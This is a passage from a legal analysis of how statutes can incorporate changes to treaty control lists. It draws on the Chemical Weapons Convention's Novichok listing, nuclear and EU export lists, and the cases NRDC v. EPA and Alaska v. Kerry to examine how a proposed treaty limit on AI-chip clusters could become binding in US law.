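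A company that made one of the new chemicals could have challenged this arrangement. It might have argued that because Congress wrote out twelve entries, an agency may not add a thirteenth, and that under *Hassett* an undated reference to a named annex adopts the annex as it stood in 1998. The government would have replied that Congress authorised regulations to carry out "the provisions of the Convention", and that Article XV is one of those provisions. The government's argument seems stronger for reporting duties, but a chip statute should be drafted to avoid the dispute. If Congress wants a limit to change with the treaty, it should not also write the original number into the statute's definitions.

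### Seven months without an American listing

The US Commerce Department published its rule on 7 January 2021, and it took effect that day, seven months after the treaty change did. According to the Federal Register's *Chemical Weapons Convention Regulations and the Export Administration Regulations* (2021), the United States had been obliged to apply the reporting and inspection requirements to the new chemicals since 7 June 2020. The department called the update "non-discretionary" and skipped public comment, partly because the obligation was already in force.

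Several American rules did apply to the new chemicals during those seven months:

- Making, keeping or using one as a weapon was a federal crime, because the criminal definition does not require a chemical to be on a schedule.
- Exporting one required a licence from the State Department, which controls such agents as military goods.
- Some members of the new families already fell under a broad entry in Schedule 2, as Kelle points out, so the lighter rules for that schedule applied to them.

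A facility that makes more than 100 grams of Schedule 1 chemicals in a year has to file declarations and accept international inspections, and a company has to give 200 days' notice before opening a new facility. The Commerce Department's regulations also limit commercial production to research, medical and pharmaceutical purposes.

The government might have argued that these duties applied from June anyway. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *General Information and Overview of the Chemical Weapons Convention Regulations (CWCR)* defines the schedules as lists "contained in the CWC", which could mean the treaty's current lists. But it refers readers to Commerce's copies, which were out of date. Commerce also wrote in 2021 that further delay would make companies wait for its amendments before they could comply in a timely way. That statement would have made it hard to penalise a company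 for failing to declare a Novichok in August 2020.

The delay seems to have done little harm. Commerce estimated that very few American companies, if any, made these chemicals, and an advisory board of scientists had reportedly found no peaceful uses for Novichoks, according to the Arms Control Association's *Updating the CWC*. Private companies, by contrast, own large numbers of AI chips and use them every day. At MIRI's assumed rate of progress, a seven-month delay would leave a chip limit almost twice as high as it should be.

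### A transition period that the treaty left out

Like MIRI's draft, the Convention did not say how long a facility had to comply if a later change brought it under the rules. The OPCW's staff filled this gap by interpretation, using the deadline for the next annual declaration. According to the OPCW's *Guidance for States Parties on Article VI Declaration Obligations and Inspections* (2020), existing facilities had to declare themselves by 2 October 2020, 117 days after the change took effect. Facilities that had already declared themselves could keep working while they updated their paperwork.

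An existing facility had almost ten months' warning, including the 180 days before the change took effect. The OPCW's solution shows that a technical body can provide a transition period without a treaty amendment, but its guidance was for states. American companies still had to wait for the Commerce Department's rule, which came 97 days after the October deadline.

### What the Senate kept for itself

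When the Senate approved the Chemical Weapons Convention in April 1997, it set different conditions for changes to the treaty's main text and additions to its lists of chemicals, called schedules. If an amendment conference changes the main text, the President must submit the amendment to the Senate for approval, as with a new treaty. An addition to the schedules does not need a Senate vote. Condition 23 requires only that the President notify the Foreign Relations Committee, report on the likely effects and consult senators about whether to object. The Senate can use this information to put pressure on the President.

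Commerce asked industry about the Novichok proposals on 14 August 2019 to help with the required report, but nobody responded. An objection would have come very late anyway, because the Executive Council had recommended the joint proposal seven months earlier and the United States was one of its sponsors. If the Senate wanted more influence over chip limits, it could require the report before the American representative proposes or supports a change.

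### Canada and Australia

Canada's experience shows how long it can take to update a fixed list, even when nobody opposes the change. Its implementing act, passed in 1995, contained a copy of the Annex. In March 2020, three months before the Novichok listing took effect, the Government of Canada (2020) introduced a bill to keep the act consistent with the treaty. Parliament did not pass that bill or a second one in the following session. The third became law on 20 June 2024, four years after the treaty change.

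The copied list was wrong throughout those four years, but subsection 2(3) gave the Convention priority over the act if the two conflicted. The parliamentary secretary Rob Oliphant told the House of Commons that the ban on possessing Schedule 1 chemicals without permission had therefore covered the new ones since 7 June 2020 (openparliament.ca, *An Act to amend the Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act*). So people in Canada could commit an offence with a chemical that was missing from the act's list. A lawyer would probably have found subsection 2(3), but many other readers would have checked only the list.

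The official date is not entirely clear either. The Canada Treaty Series' *Amendments to the Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling* (2023) gives 5 February 2021 as the day the changes took effect for Canada, eight months after the date Oliphant gave, with no explanation on the cover.

The Parliament of Canada's *An Act to amend the Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act* (2024) repealed the copied list of chemicals. The implementation Act now defines the Convention as the treaty "as amended from time to time pursuant to Article XV", which is dynamic incorporation, so the next chemical that the OPCW lists will be covered in Canada without another bill. However, the government must still update separate regulations on imports. The Canada Gazette's *Order Amending the Import Control List* (2022), for example, added the Novichoks to those regulations.

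Australia used a delegated definition and updated it without delay. Officials checked that nobody in the country had an interest in producing or using the chemicals, then amended the regulations. The Australian foreign ministry's *Amendment of the Chemical Weapons (Prohibition) Regulations 1997* records that the amendment took effect on 7 June 2020, the day of the treaty change. The United States had the same 180 days' notice and also needed only a regulation, but it took seven months longer, so even with delegation a prompt update depends on officials doing the work on time.

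### A ban based on purpose

In September 2018, British prosecutors charged two Russian men over the Salisbury attack. The charges included using and possessing a Novichok contrary to the Chemical Weapons Act 1996, although the OPCW's listing of Novichoks did not take effect until 21 months later.

They could do this because the ban on chemical weapons does not depend on the schedules. Under the general purpose criterion in Article II of the Convention, any toxic chemical is a chemical weapon unless somebody intends it for a permitted purpose and its type and quantity are consistent with that purpose. Chlorine, for instance, is not on any schedule, and a water company may store it to disinfect its supply, but it becomes a chemical weapon when soldiers put it in a bomb. As Costanzi Research explains, using Novichoks as weapons was illegal before 2020, and the listing added the duties to declare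 them and accept inspections.

Courts may read a definition this broad narrowly. American prosecutors used the chemical weapons statute against Carol Anne Bond, who had spread irritant chemicals on the car door, mailbox and doorknob of a woman who was pregnant by Bond's husband. The victim burned her thumb. In *Bond v. United States* (2014), the Supreme Court overturned the conviction. The majority held that Congress had not clearly meant the statute to cover an ordinary local assault, even though its words seemed to fit.

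A treaty on AI hardware could use a similar backstop, covering any computing equipment that a person uses, or intends to use, for a forbidden training run, even if the equipment does not meet the definition of a covered chip cluster. This would catch an owner who builds several clusters of exactly 16 H100-equivalents and plans to connect them later, as well as a developer who trains a forbidden model on gaming cards that the annex does not list.

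The quantity test would be especially useful. If a company claimed to need 5,000 H100s to run a small customer-service chatbot, an inspector could reasonably suspect another purpose, as they could if a laboratory studying antidotes claimed to need a tonne of nerve agent.

Intent is harder to judge with chips than with nerve agents. Novichoks have almost no innocent uses, so having one without permission is suspicious in itself. The same H100 can run a lawful service and later train a forbidden model without looking any different, so inspectors would need to see the workload or the owner's plans. They might not even know whom to ask about a small cluster.

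A purpose test cannot replace a numerical limit, because MIRI's draft is meant to put chips under supervision before anybody misuses them. An owner of 20 H100s with no forbidden purpose would have nothing to declare under a purpose test, so inspectors would never learn of the cluster. The test would not affect the two-server firm either, as long as its work was lawful. The firm would still not have to register until domestic law adopted the lower limit.

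### The Nuclear Suppliers Group

Nuclear exporters keep their export lists through the Nuclear Suppliers Group, without a treaty. They formed it after India tested a nuclear device in 1974 using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The group has 48 member governments, including the United States, Russia and China.

The International Atomic Energy Agency publishes the Nuclear Suppliers Group's export lists in a document called INFCIRC/254. Part 1 covers goods made especially for nuclear use, such as reactor vessels and enrichment centrifuges. It is called the trigger list because exporting an item on it triggers a requirement for international inspections in the receiving country. Part 2 covers dual-use goods, such as precision machine tools, which also have ordinary industrial uses.

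Members change both nuclear export lists by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal. The lists are not legally binding. A government that fails to update its law after a change breaks a political commitment, and its companies don't have to follow the change until national law requires it.

A small addition to the trigger list in 2013 followed the usual route. Meeting in Prague that June, the members finished a three-year review and agreed on 54 changes, including the addition of external thermal shields, structures that reduce heat loss from a reactor and protect its containment vessel.

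In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses exports of nuclear equipment, while the Commerce Department handles most dual-use goods. The commission added thermal shields to its export regulations, effective August 2014, fourteen months after the Prague meeting. The EU added them to its own list at the end of December 2014, about eighteen months after the meeting. The group sets no legal deadline for these updates, so neither had missed one.

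### The EU list and blocked consensus

The EU combines the lists of the Nuclear Suppliers Group and several similar groups in Annex I of its dual-use regulation. An EU regulation applies directly to companies in all 27 member states, so a change to Annex I takes effect without a vote in any national parliament.

Until 2014, the European Parliament and the Council had to pass each update to the EU's dual-use export control list as ordinary legislation, and the list then in use dated from 2012. In 2014 they gave the Commission power to update the list by delegated act, and the first update made this way added thermal shields. The Commission has since revised the list about once a year. Under the current regulation, Regulation 2021/821, the Parliament and the Council have two months to object to an update and can extend this period by another two.

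The Commission can change Annex I only in line with obligations and commitments that the member states have accepted, mainly as members of the export-control groups. This limit matters for a chip treaty because the Commission cannot add controls of its own, and a government outside the EU can delay changes to the European list by blocking consensus in one of the groups.

After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, it became harder to agree on new export controls, mostly in the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 states that covers conventional weapons and dual-use goods, including advanced electronics. Russia is a member and was able to block new controls on technologies such as quantum computers and chipmaking equipment. Several European governments, including Spain, the Netherlands and France, put such items on national lists instead. In September 2024 the United States introduced similar controls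 and waived the licence requirement for many exports to countries with equivalent ones.

The Commission added many of these items to Annex I in an update adopted on 8 September 2025. The additions were quantum computers, chipmaking equipment and some advanced computing chips, including items that the Wassenaar Arrangement had not formally adopted. Neither the Parliament nor the Council objected, and the update took effect on 15 November.

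The legal basis for this could be challenged. The Commission relied on commitments that member states had accepted within the groups, even where a blocked vote had prevented a formal decision. An exporter could argue that a state cannot accept a commitment its group never adopted. If a court agreed, the Commission would have exceeded its power for those items, although national governments could still control them under their own lists.

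A chip treaty would probably face the same difficulty. Under MIRI's November draft, either the United States or China could veto lowering the limit from 16 to 8. Other countries would then stay at 16 if their statutes only let an official "conform" to the treaty. Willing countries could act together, as the European governments did, if their statutes let the official set a lower limit independently. But their limit would not bind owners elsewhere, and companies might move their chips to countries that kept the higher limit.

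The chemical and nuclear systems, and the EU's method of updating its list, compare as follows:

| | Chemical Weapons Convention schedules | Nuclear Suppliers Group lists | EU dual-use list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides? | The parties, after the Executive Council makes a recommendation | The 48 member governments | The European Commission, unless the Parliament or the Council objects |
| What vote is needed? | None if nobody objects within 90 days; otherwise consensus or two-thirds at the Conference | Consensus | No legislative vote |
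| Can a state opt out? | No, though it can object and delay the decision | It can block the change, or break a political promise by not applying it | No |
| Does the change bind? | It binds states; companies need a rule in domestic law | No | It binds companies directly |
| How long before domestic effect? | 180 days under the treaty, then no further delay in Australia and seven months in the United States | No deadline; the 2013 change took about 14 months in the United States and 18 in the EU | About two months after the Commission adopted the 2025 update |

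## Whether a treaty body's decision counts as domestic law

American courts are reluctant to apply a treaty body's decision directly unless Congress has clearly told them to. Doing so could in theory have closed the seven-month American gap after the Novichok listing.

The leading case, *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), concerned an international court's judgment. Texas had sentenced José Medellín, a Mexican citizen, to death for murder. The police had never told him that he could contact the Mexican consulate, although a treaty required them to. In 2004 the International Court of Justice ruled that the United States had to review his case and those of 50 other Mexicans, and the President then directed state courts to comply. The Supreme Court held that Texas did not have to comply. The majority accepted that the judgment bound the United States internationally, according to the opinion on FindLaw.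 But under the UN Charter each member only "undertakes to comply" with such judgments, which the majority read as a promise that governments would act in the future. To become domestic law, the judgment needed an implementing statute or a self-executing treaty, and the President could not create either by order. The majority added that Congress "knows how" to give international decisions domestic effect, and cited a statute that makes the awards of investment tribunals enforceable in American courts. Three justices dissented, according to the Supreme Court's docket.

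*Medellín* leaves open what happens when Congress has passed a statute and the treaty body then changes the rules. Two lower courts reached opposite results in that situation, one in a case about a pesticide and the other in a case about ship fuel.

### Adjustments and decisions under the Montreal Protocol

The pesticide case arose under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which commits countries to phase out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. The Senate approved the treaty in 1988, and Congress wrote its terms into the Clean Air Act in 1990.

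The parties to the Montreal Protocol can tighten the schedule for a chemical it already controls by adopting an "adjustment". If they try and fail to reach consensus, they can adopt it by a two-thirds vote that includes majorities of both the developing and the developed countries voting. The adjustment binds every party without ratification, even those that voted against it, normally six months after the parties receive formal notice. Adding a new chemical requires a formal amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it.

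At their annual meetings the parties also take what they call "decisions", for example on how to apply an exemption. Judge Randolph's 2006 opinion for the federal appeals court in Washington in *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Environmental Protection Agency* quotes the Clean Air Act's definition of the Protocol, 42 U.S.C. § 7671(9). The definition includes adjustments that the parties adopt and amendments that have entered into force, but it does not mention decisions.

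In 1997 the parties used an adjustment to ban methyl bromide, a gas that farmers inject into soil to kill pests before planting. Developed countries had to stop producing and importing it by 2005, except for uses the parties agreed were critical. Congress responded in 1998 by telling the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to end production on a schedule "in accordance with, but not more stringent than" the Protocol's schedule as it stood on 21 October 1998.

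That clause uses static incorporation, although the statute's general definition is dynamic. If the parties had later brought the ban forward to 2003, the general definition would have adopted the new date, while the 1998 clause would have kept the old one. The clause would presumably have prevailed because it was newer and more specific. Congress could treat chips the same way, following a treaty's revisions in general but fixing one sensitive number until it votes to change it.

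### The methyl bromide case

The EPA began collecting requests for critical uses in May 2002, and the United States asked the other parties for about 10,000 tonnes in sixteen categories of use. The parties deadlocked in November 2003. At a special meeting in March 2004 they allowed the United States

8,942 tonnes of critical use = 7,659 tonnes of new production and imports + 1,283 tonnes from existing stocks.

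The decision also stated that each country should take its available stocks into account and apply criteria that the parties had set in 1997. Under those criteria, countries could allow new production only if existing stocks were insufficient and users had taken all feasible steps to reduce their needs.

The EPA's rule of December 2004 allowed the full amounts and also let other users draw on the stocks. The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group, objected that the agency should have subtracted all existing stocks from new production, reserved those stocks for critical uses, and checked whether farmers could manage with less. The evidence suggested that American stocks were at least as large as the 2005 allocation, so NRDC's reading might have left no room for new production. NRDC's expert estimated that the production allowed would cause more than ten deaths and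 over 2,000 cases of non-fatal skin cancer.

The Clean Air Act lets the EPA exempt critical uses only "to the extent consistent with the Montreal Protocol", and the Protocol exempts only what the parties decide to permit. NRDC argued that the parties' decisions, and all their conditions, therefore limited what the EPA could do.

The court rejected that conclusion. It held that the decisions were not "law" within the meaning of the Clean Air Act and that federal courts could not enforce them. Randolph gave several reasons:

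- Nothing in the Protocol suggested that later agreements about the exemption would bind domestic courts.
- The Protocol set no conditions for the exemption, so the decisions filled a gap in the treaty and did not interpret its words.
- The clause on critical uses was an "agreement to agree", which courts usually refuse to enforce between parties to a contract.
- When the parties met again to settle the amounts for 2006, they did not start the Protocol's procedure against countries that break its rules, which suggested that they saw the decisions as political commitments.

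He compared the case to an imaginary treaty with France and Germany to save fuel. If diplomats later agreed on a speed limit of 45 miles per hour, nobody would think they had changed American law.

Randolph also wrote that if the decisions were law, Congress had either given lawmaking power to an international body or allowed treaty amendments without the President's signature and the Senate's consent. He saw "significant constitutional problems" in both. The court did not resolve these problems, but used them as a reason to prefer a reading of the statute that avoided them. A case note in the *American Journal of International Law*, *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2007), therefore classes the constitutional remarks as dicta, meaning comments that do not bind later courts.

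Judge Edwards, who agreed with the result, wrote separately to emphasise that the holding was "precise and limited". He relied mainly on the fact that the decisions did not clarify any ambiguous term in the Protocol. He contrasted them with a 1966 agreement among the world's major airlines, which another appeals court had used to work out when a passenger is "embarking" under an older aviation treaty. He also declined to say whether a tribunal's judgment would bind the United States if the country had promised in a treaty to accept the result, a question the Supreme Court largely answered two years later in *Medellín*.

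The court also did not rule on adjustments, and both sides agreed that the 2004 decision was not one. The judges did treat the ban on methyl bromide, which had come from an adjustment, as part of the Protocol. But this is weak evidence of how courts would treat other adjustments, because Congress had endorsed the ban in 1998.

### Critics and defenders

Duncan Hollis, a law professor who had advised the American delegation at the 2003 and 2004 meetings, criticised the ruling in *NRDC v. EPA* (Opinio Juris, 2006). He thought the court had recognised only two kinds of decision, those that courts can enforce and those that are merely political. Many decisions bind the United States internationally but give nobody a right to sue, so they fit neither group. Hollis had never heard anyone at the meetings suggest that the decisions lacked legal force. He also doubted the inference from the parties'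 silence about the EPA's rule, since they might simply have thought it complied.

Hollis is persuasive about international law, but his point would not necessarily have helped NRDC. John Knox, replying to the post, observed that the Clean Air Act may have ruled out Hollis's middle category in this case. Congress had told the EPA to act consistently with the Protocol, so if the decisions were binding under the Protocol, a court would seem to have to enforce them. Knox also asked how the court would treat an adjustment, which the Protocol expressly makes binding on all parties. Under its reasoning, the court would have to either call the adjustment a political commitment despite that text or confront the constitutional problem it had avoided.

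Hollis feared that the EPA could now ignore the limits on critical uses altogether. The Protocol's text offers some protection against that, because it bans all production except what the parties permit, and the ban remains without a valid permission. An EPA rule allowing 20,000 tonnes would therefore conflict with the Protocol itself as well as with a decision. The dispute was only about the conditions attached to a permission. The *American Journal of International Law* note points out that the court never decided whether the parties could set such conditions. If they could not, NRDC would have lost on a much narrower ground, and the judges would not have needed to call the decisions political.

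The longest attack on the ruling is Cotter (2008), *Unconstitutionally Limiting Congressional Treaty Power*. Cotter argues well from the statute, which forbids interpreting the Clean Air Act in a way that would "abrogate" American duties under the Protocol. He also shows why the speed limit is a poor comparison. The imaginary fuel treaty never mentioned speed limits, whereas the Protocol banned methyl bromide by name and left only the exceptions to later agreement. He considers these exceptions details of the kind that Congress has let others fill in since the 1820s.

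Other parts of Cotter's case are weaker. He quotes the Protocol's statement that certain decisions "shall be binding on all Parties", but that sentence is about adjustments, and NRDC had conceded that it was not relying on an adjustment. He also assumes that treaties take effect as domestic law without a statute, which the Supreme Court had rejected as a general rule in *Medellín* in March 2008.

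Supporters of the ruling mostly welcomed its constitutional remarks. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Delegation to International Treaty Organizations* acknowledges that the court did not forbid Congress to delegate to an international body, but argues that such a body is very different from a domestic agency because it is not bound by American law or accountable to American voters. Julian Ku, whose scholarship the court cited, wrote on Opinio Juris that the court had rejected "what it suggested would be" an impermissible delegation.

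The court did not hold that Congress cannot delegate lawmaking power to an international organisation, although Unenumerated's *An international non-delegation doctrine* (2006) says that it "has held" this. Randolph wrote that side agreements are not the law of the land "[w]ithout congressional action", which implies that Congress could change their status. A lawyer for a chip owner might well cite the case for the broader proposition, so the drafters of a chip statute should know that the actual holding is narrower.

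### Ship fuel in Alaska

Seven years later, a federal trial court considered a statute in which Congress had been more explicit. Annex VI of the International Convention for the Prevention of Pollution from Ships (MARPOL) limits air pollution and allows stricter limits in "emission control areas". In April 2009 the United States and Canada proposed such an area along their coasts, including the south-east and south-central coasts of Alaska.

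MARPOL uses tacit acceptance, under which an amendment binds every party that does not object by a deadline. For the North American area, the procedure went as follows:

1. In March 2010 the parties adopted the amendment at the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping. This required two-thirds of the parties present and voting.
2. The parties then had a period to object, which under MARPOL must last at least ten months. The amendment would have failed if a third of the parties had objected, or parties with half of the world's merchant tonnage.
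3. No party objected, so the amendment entered into force on 1 August 2011, six months after the parties were deemed to have accepted it. A state that had declined would not have been bound.
4. The EPA and the Coast Guard began enforcing it on 1 August 2012.

At the time, ships in the area had to use fuel with no more than 10,000 parts per million of sulphur, compared with 35,000 elsewhere, and the limit was due to fall to 1,000 in 2015. Alaska sued in July 2012. The state feared higher shipping costs for its economy, including a seafood industry that supported 78,500 jobs, according to the Anchorage Daily News (2013). The Resource Development Council, an association of Alaskan industries, joined the case on the state's side.

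Congress implemented MARPOL through the Act to Prevent Pollution from Ships of 1980, which it extended to Annex VI in 2008. The Act makes it unlawful to violate MARPOL, and it defines the treaty to include amendments "which have entered into force for the United States". It therefore incorporates amendments dynamically, but only once they bind the country.

A separate section, 33 U.S.C. § 1909, determines who may accept an amendment. Under subsection (a), the President generally may do so after the Senate consents (GovInfo, *MARPOL Protocol; proposed amendments*). Under subsection (b), the Secretary of State may instead take "appropriate action" on amendments to several annexes, including Annex VI, after consulting the EPA or the department that runs the Coast Guard. Subsection (c) lets the Secretary declare that the United States does not accept an amendment.

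### The court's answers

The U.S. District Court for the District of Alaska dismissed *Alaska v. Kerry* on 17 September 2013. Alaska had argued, among other things, that the Secretary should not have accepted the amendment because the proposal lacked some of the environmental and weather data that Annex VI requires. The EPA had acknowledged in 2009 that its air quality models did not extend to Alaska. Judge Gleason (2013) held that courts could not review this claim, because Congress had left the choice to the Secretary without setting standards for it, and because a ruling against an amendment that the United States had proposed would embarrass the country abroad.

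Press coverage focused on that part of the decision. But Gleason also held that courts can decide whether the Constitution allows the arrangement, and she answered that question in several steps.

Gleason first addressed the challengers' argument that a treaty amendment, like the original treaty, needs the Senate's consent. She found that the Senate had consented in advance. When the State Department submitted Annex VI in 2003, it explained that accepting later amendments would not require another vote. Senator Biden said the same in the record of a 2005 hearing, and the Senate approved the annex in 2006. The Resource Development Council replied that senators had expected only technical updates, and a 1980 House report did describe the quick procedure as a way to update "technical provisions". Gleason relied instead on the text of section 1909, which exempts amendments to Annex VI without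 limiting the exemption to technical ones.

Alaska also cited *Medellín* to argue that both houses of Congress had to pass a law after the amendment. Gleason distinguished that case because no statute had implemented the international judgment there, whereas the Act to Prevent Pollution from Ships already covered amendments in force. Congress also had a long history of passing laws like this in advance, on subjects such as postal agreements and whaling. She acknowledged that past practice cannot create a power, but said it can show that Congress consented to what the executive was doing.

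Gleason rejected the claim that power had been delegated to the IMO because the Secretary of State could reject any amendment, which left the final decision to an American official. The Resource Development Council objected that the Secretary had merely failed to reject the amendment. It cited an appeals court ruling that the Agriculture Secretary's silence did not protect fruit growers on a committee from an antitrust suit over standards they had no authority to issue. Gleason thought the comparison failed because that case did not concern the constitutionality of a delegation. Elsewhere in the opinion, she treated the Secretary of State's silence as an affirmative decision to accept.

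The remaining issue was Congress's delegation to the Secretary. When Congress delegates power to an official, it must provide an intelligible principle to follow, and Gleason found one in the limits on what the Secretary could accept. An amendment reached the Secretary only after passing through the treaty's procedure and the IMO's review. She added that courts apply the intelligible-principle test less strictly in foreign affairs.

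This last step is the least convincing. Gleason had already held that the criteria in Annex VI gave a court no standard for reviewing the Secretary's choice, yet she relied on the same criteria to show that the Secretary's power had limits. She reconciled these positions by separating what the Secretary may accept from the reasons for accepting it. The distinction is logically sound, but it means that the IMO applies the criteria and no American court checks the result. A judge who took the nondelegation doctrine more seriously might not accept that.

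The case also shows that an amendment can change domestic duties without any regulation. Alaska at first challenged a 2010 EPA rule on ship emissions for lack of proper notice, but it dropped that claim because everyone agreed that the treaty amendment, not the EPA, had created the emission control area.

### Appeal and authority

*Alaska v. Kerry* is the ruling of a single trial judge, and no other court has to follow it. Gutierrez (2013), in *Judge dismisses emissions control area lawsuit*, reported that Governor Sean Parnell's office said the state might appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. There is no sign of an appellate decision. Law360's *State of Alaska v. Kerry et al* lists nothing after the dismissal, and Earthjustice, which defended the fuel rule for environmental groups, mentions no appeal in *Defending Pollution Limits for Large Diesel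 Ships*. According to one online copy of Gleason's opinion, six later opinions cite it.

*NRDC v. EPA* has more authority because it comes from an appeals court that hears many challenges to federal regulations. But it is mainly a ruling about the wording of one statute, so a court could follow both decisions without contradiction.

### What separates the two cases

The most important difference is in the wording of the statutes. The shipping act expressly covers amendments in force, so Gleason did not have to guess whether Congress had meant to include them. The Clean Air Act mentions adjustments and amendments but not decisions. The judges in *NRDC* therefore had to guess whether Congress had meant to include decisions, and they relied on their constitutional doubts to settle the question.

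The form of the change also mattered. The emission control area was added to the text of Annex VI through a procedure that senators knew about when they approved the annex, whereas the methyl bromide conditions were set out in a meeting report, outside the Protocol's text.

The United States agreed to the 2004 decision, which the parties adopted by consensus, so in practice it could have refused that decision too. An American official's power to refuse therefore explains less of the difference than it seems to. The Clean Air Act lacked a provision naming an official who could accept or reject a decision as a matter of domestic law. For Gleason, by contrast, the Secretary's power to refuse fully answered the claim that the IMO was making American law.

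Adjustments combine features of both cases, and neither court ruled on them:

| | Decision on critical uses (*NRDC v. EPA*) | Amendment to Annex VI (*Alaska v. Kerry*) | Adjustment to the Montreal Protocol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the statute mention this kind of change? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Does it change the treaty's own terms? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Can the United States refuse it? | Yes, by blocking consensus | Yes, through the Secretary of State | Not if enough other parties vote for it |
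| Is it domestic law? | No | Yes | No ruling in either case |

### A lower chip limit

Suppose the technical body in MIRI's draft lowers the limit from 16 to 8 without a veto. The two-server firm refuses to register its chips, and the government takes it to court.

If the statute only requires owners to act "consistently with the Agreement", the firm has a good defence under *NRDC*. The government would reply that the new limit resembles an adjustment rather than a side decision, because Article XIV of the draft lets the technical body change the definition itself. That argument is reasonable, but the Clean Air Act mentions adjustments by name, and this statute would not mention revisions. The firm would probably win, especially if it faced a penalty.

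The result would change if Congress copied the shipping act by writing a statute that covers revisions "which have entered into force for the United States" and names an official who may reject them. Under *Alaska v. Kerry*, the firm would then have to register. It could not ask a court to decide whether 8 was scientifically justified, just as Alaska could not dispute the air quality data.

The firm might still argue that the technical body had exceeded its powers. Gleason discussed *Hopson v. Kreps*, a 1980 appeals court case in which a plaintiff claimed that the International Whaling Commission had no authority over Native Alaskans hunting from small boats. The court agreed to hear the claim because it concerned the limits of the power Congress had granted. An owner of gaming cards could bring a similar claim if the technical body used its power over the "size" of clusters to add a new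 category of chip. But courts are unlikely to order the government to veto a revision. In another whaling case, *Adams v. Vance*, an appeals court overturned an order that would have forced the Secretary of State to object to the commission's ban on hunting bowhead whales.

Because MIRI's current text has no deadline for vetoes like MARPOL's deadline for objections, the firm could plausibly argue that the lower limit was still only a proposal and had not "entered into force". Either the treaty or the statute would need to set the date when a new limit takes effect.

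Under the earlier version of the draft, in which the Council can outvote the United States, an express reference in the statute would not be enough to bring a lower limit within *Alaska v. Kerry*, because no American official could refuse it. Congress could let an official refuse it by keeping the limit at 16 in domestic law. This would weaken the claim that foreigners were making American law, but using that power would break the chip treaty. Under MARPOL, a state that rejects an amendment in time has no duty to apply it.

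The thirty-day emergency change is even harder to treat as domestic law. Section 1909 requires the agencies to advise the Secretary of State at least thirty days before the deadline for objections. If a chip statute used the same timetable, consultation would take up all thirty days of the emergency limit. Because the limit takes effect immediately, it would also cover the firm before any American official had a chance to refuse it. Gleason's reasoning does not extend that far, so Congress would probably have to give a domestic official the power to adopt the emergency limit quickly.

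Some decisions of the technical body could influence a court even if the statute did not mention them. The word "primarily" in the draft's definition of an AI chip is ambiguous. If the technical body published guidance on how to apply that word to a chip sold for both gaming and AI, a judge could use the guidance as evidence of what the parties meant, much as Judge Edwards thought courts could use the airlines' agreement. A judge could not treat a decision to lower the limit from 16 to 8 as an interpretation, because "16" cannot be read to mean 8.

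## Letting the executive branch decide which chips are covered

A statute that lets an American official change the definition avoids the difficulty in *NRDC v. EPA*, because no court has to ask whether a treaty body's decision is law. If the technical body lowered the limit from 16 H100-equivalents to 8, the Secretary of Commerce would issue a regulation with the same number, and the two-server firm's duty to register would come from that regulation. But the firm could then invoke the nondelegation doctrine, the American rule that Congress may not give away its legislative power. Its argument would have four premises:

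1. Only Congress may make federal law.
2. Deciding whose property is subject to a new duty is making law.
3. The statute gives the Secretary so little guidance that the decision is really the Secretary's own.
4. The statute's connection with a treaty does not excuse this.

All four have to hold for the firm to win.

### Making law and carrying it out

Only Congress may legislate, because Article I of the Constitution gives it "all legislative Powers". The government would argue that Congress can still leave some matters to the discretion of the other branches, which the Supreme Court accepted as early as 1825. Almost every modern regulation depends on this discretion.

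The claim that the Secretary would be making law is more contentious. To the firm, the regulation looks exactly like a new law, because once it takes effect the firm can no longer legally keep sixteen H100s without telling anyone, as it could the day before.

The government would answer that Congress had already decided that clusters large enough to be dangerous must be registered, and had left the Secretary to decide how large that is. Other agencies make similar decisions. Congress told the EPA to set air quality standards at levels "requisite to protect the public health". The Supreme Court upheld that instruction in 2001, although a stricter standard can impose costs on a factory that has changed nothing. The government's answer works only if Congress gave the Secretary a standard to apply, so most cases depend on how much guidance the statute contains.

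### The intelligible principle

The test of whether Congress has given an agency an "intelligible principle" dates from 1928 and is easy to pass. The *Harvard Law Review*'s case note *FCC v. Consumers' Research* counts only two times the Supreme Court has struck down a statute for delegating too much power, both in 1935. One let the President ban the transport of certain petroleum products without saying when or why he should. The other let him approve "codes of fair competition" for whole industries, guided by little more than a general wish for economic recovery.

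The most recent full explanation of the test is the Supreme Court's *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), decided by six votes to three. In 1996 Congress required telecommunications carriers to pay into a fund that subsidises service for rural areas, poor households, schools, libraries and rural hospitals. It set neither an amount nor a rate. Instead, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) calculates a percentage every quarter:

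contribution factor = the fund's projected expenses ÷ the carriers' projected revenue

For the first quarter of 2022 the factor was 25.2%, so a carrier expecting revenue of $100 million owed $25.2 million. Consumers' Research, a nonprofit, argued that Congress had given the FCC the power to tax. A federal appeals court ruled in its favour, but the Supreme Court reversed that decision. The Court also held that a private company could help run the fund, because the FCC made the final decisions.

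Justice Kagan wrote for the majority that a statute must set out the general policy the agency is to pursue and the boundaries of its authority. The statute's standards must also be clear enough for courts and the public to tell whether the agency has followed the law. As the Supreme Court had held in earlier cases, Congress must give more guidance when an agency's action will "affect the entire national economy" than when the agency settles a narrow technical point, such as which grain elevators count as "country elevators".

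Lowering a chip limit from 16 to 8 seems closer to the grain elevator example, because large data centres already have far more than 16 chips and the change would affect only owners of small clusters. Extending the definition to gaming cards could affect a very large number of people, so a court would probably expect Congress to have said much more about when the Secretary may do that.

Congress had described the subsidised service as an "evolving level" of telecommunications that the FCC would redefine as technology advanced. The majority rejected the challengers' argument that this let the FCC redefine it as it pleased, because the FCC has to apply the same criteria each time. It may subsidise only services that are affordable, essential to education, public health or public safety, and already bought by a substantial majority of residential customers. By the same reasoning, Congress could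 let the Secretary change a chip limit repeatedly to match a treaty's changing definition, as long as the criteria for changing it stayed the same.

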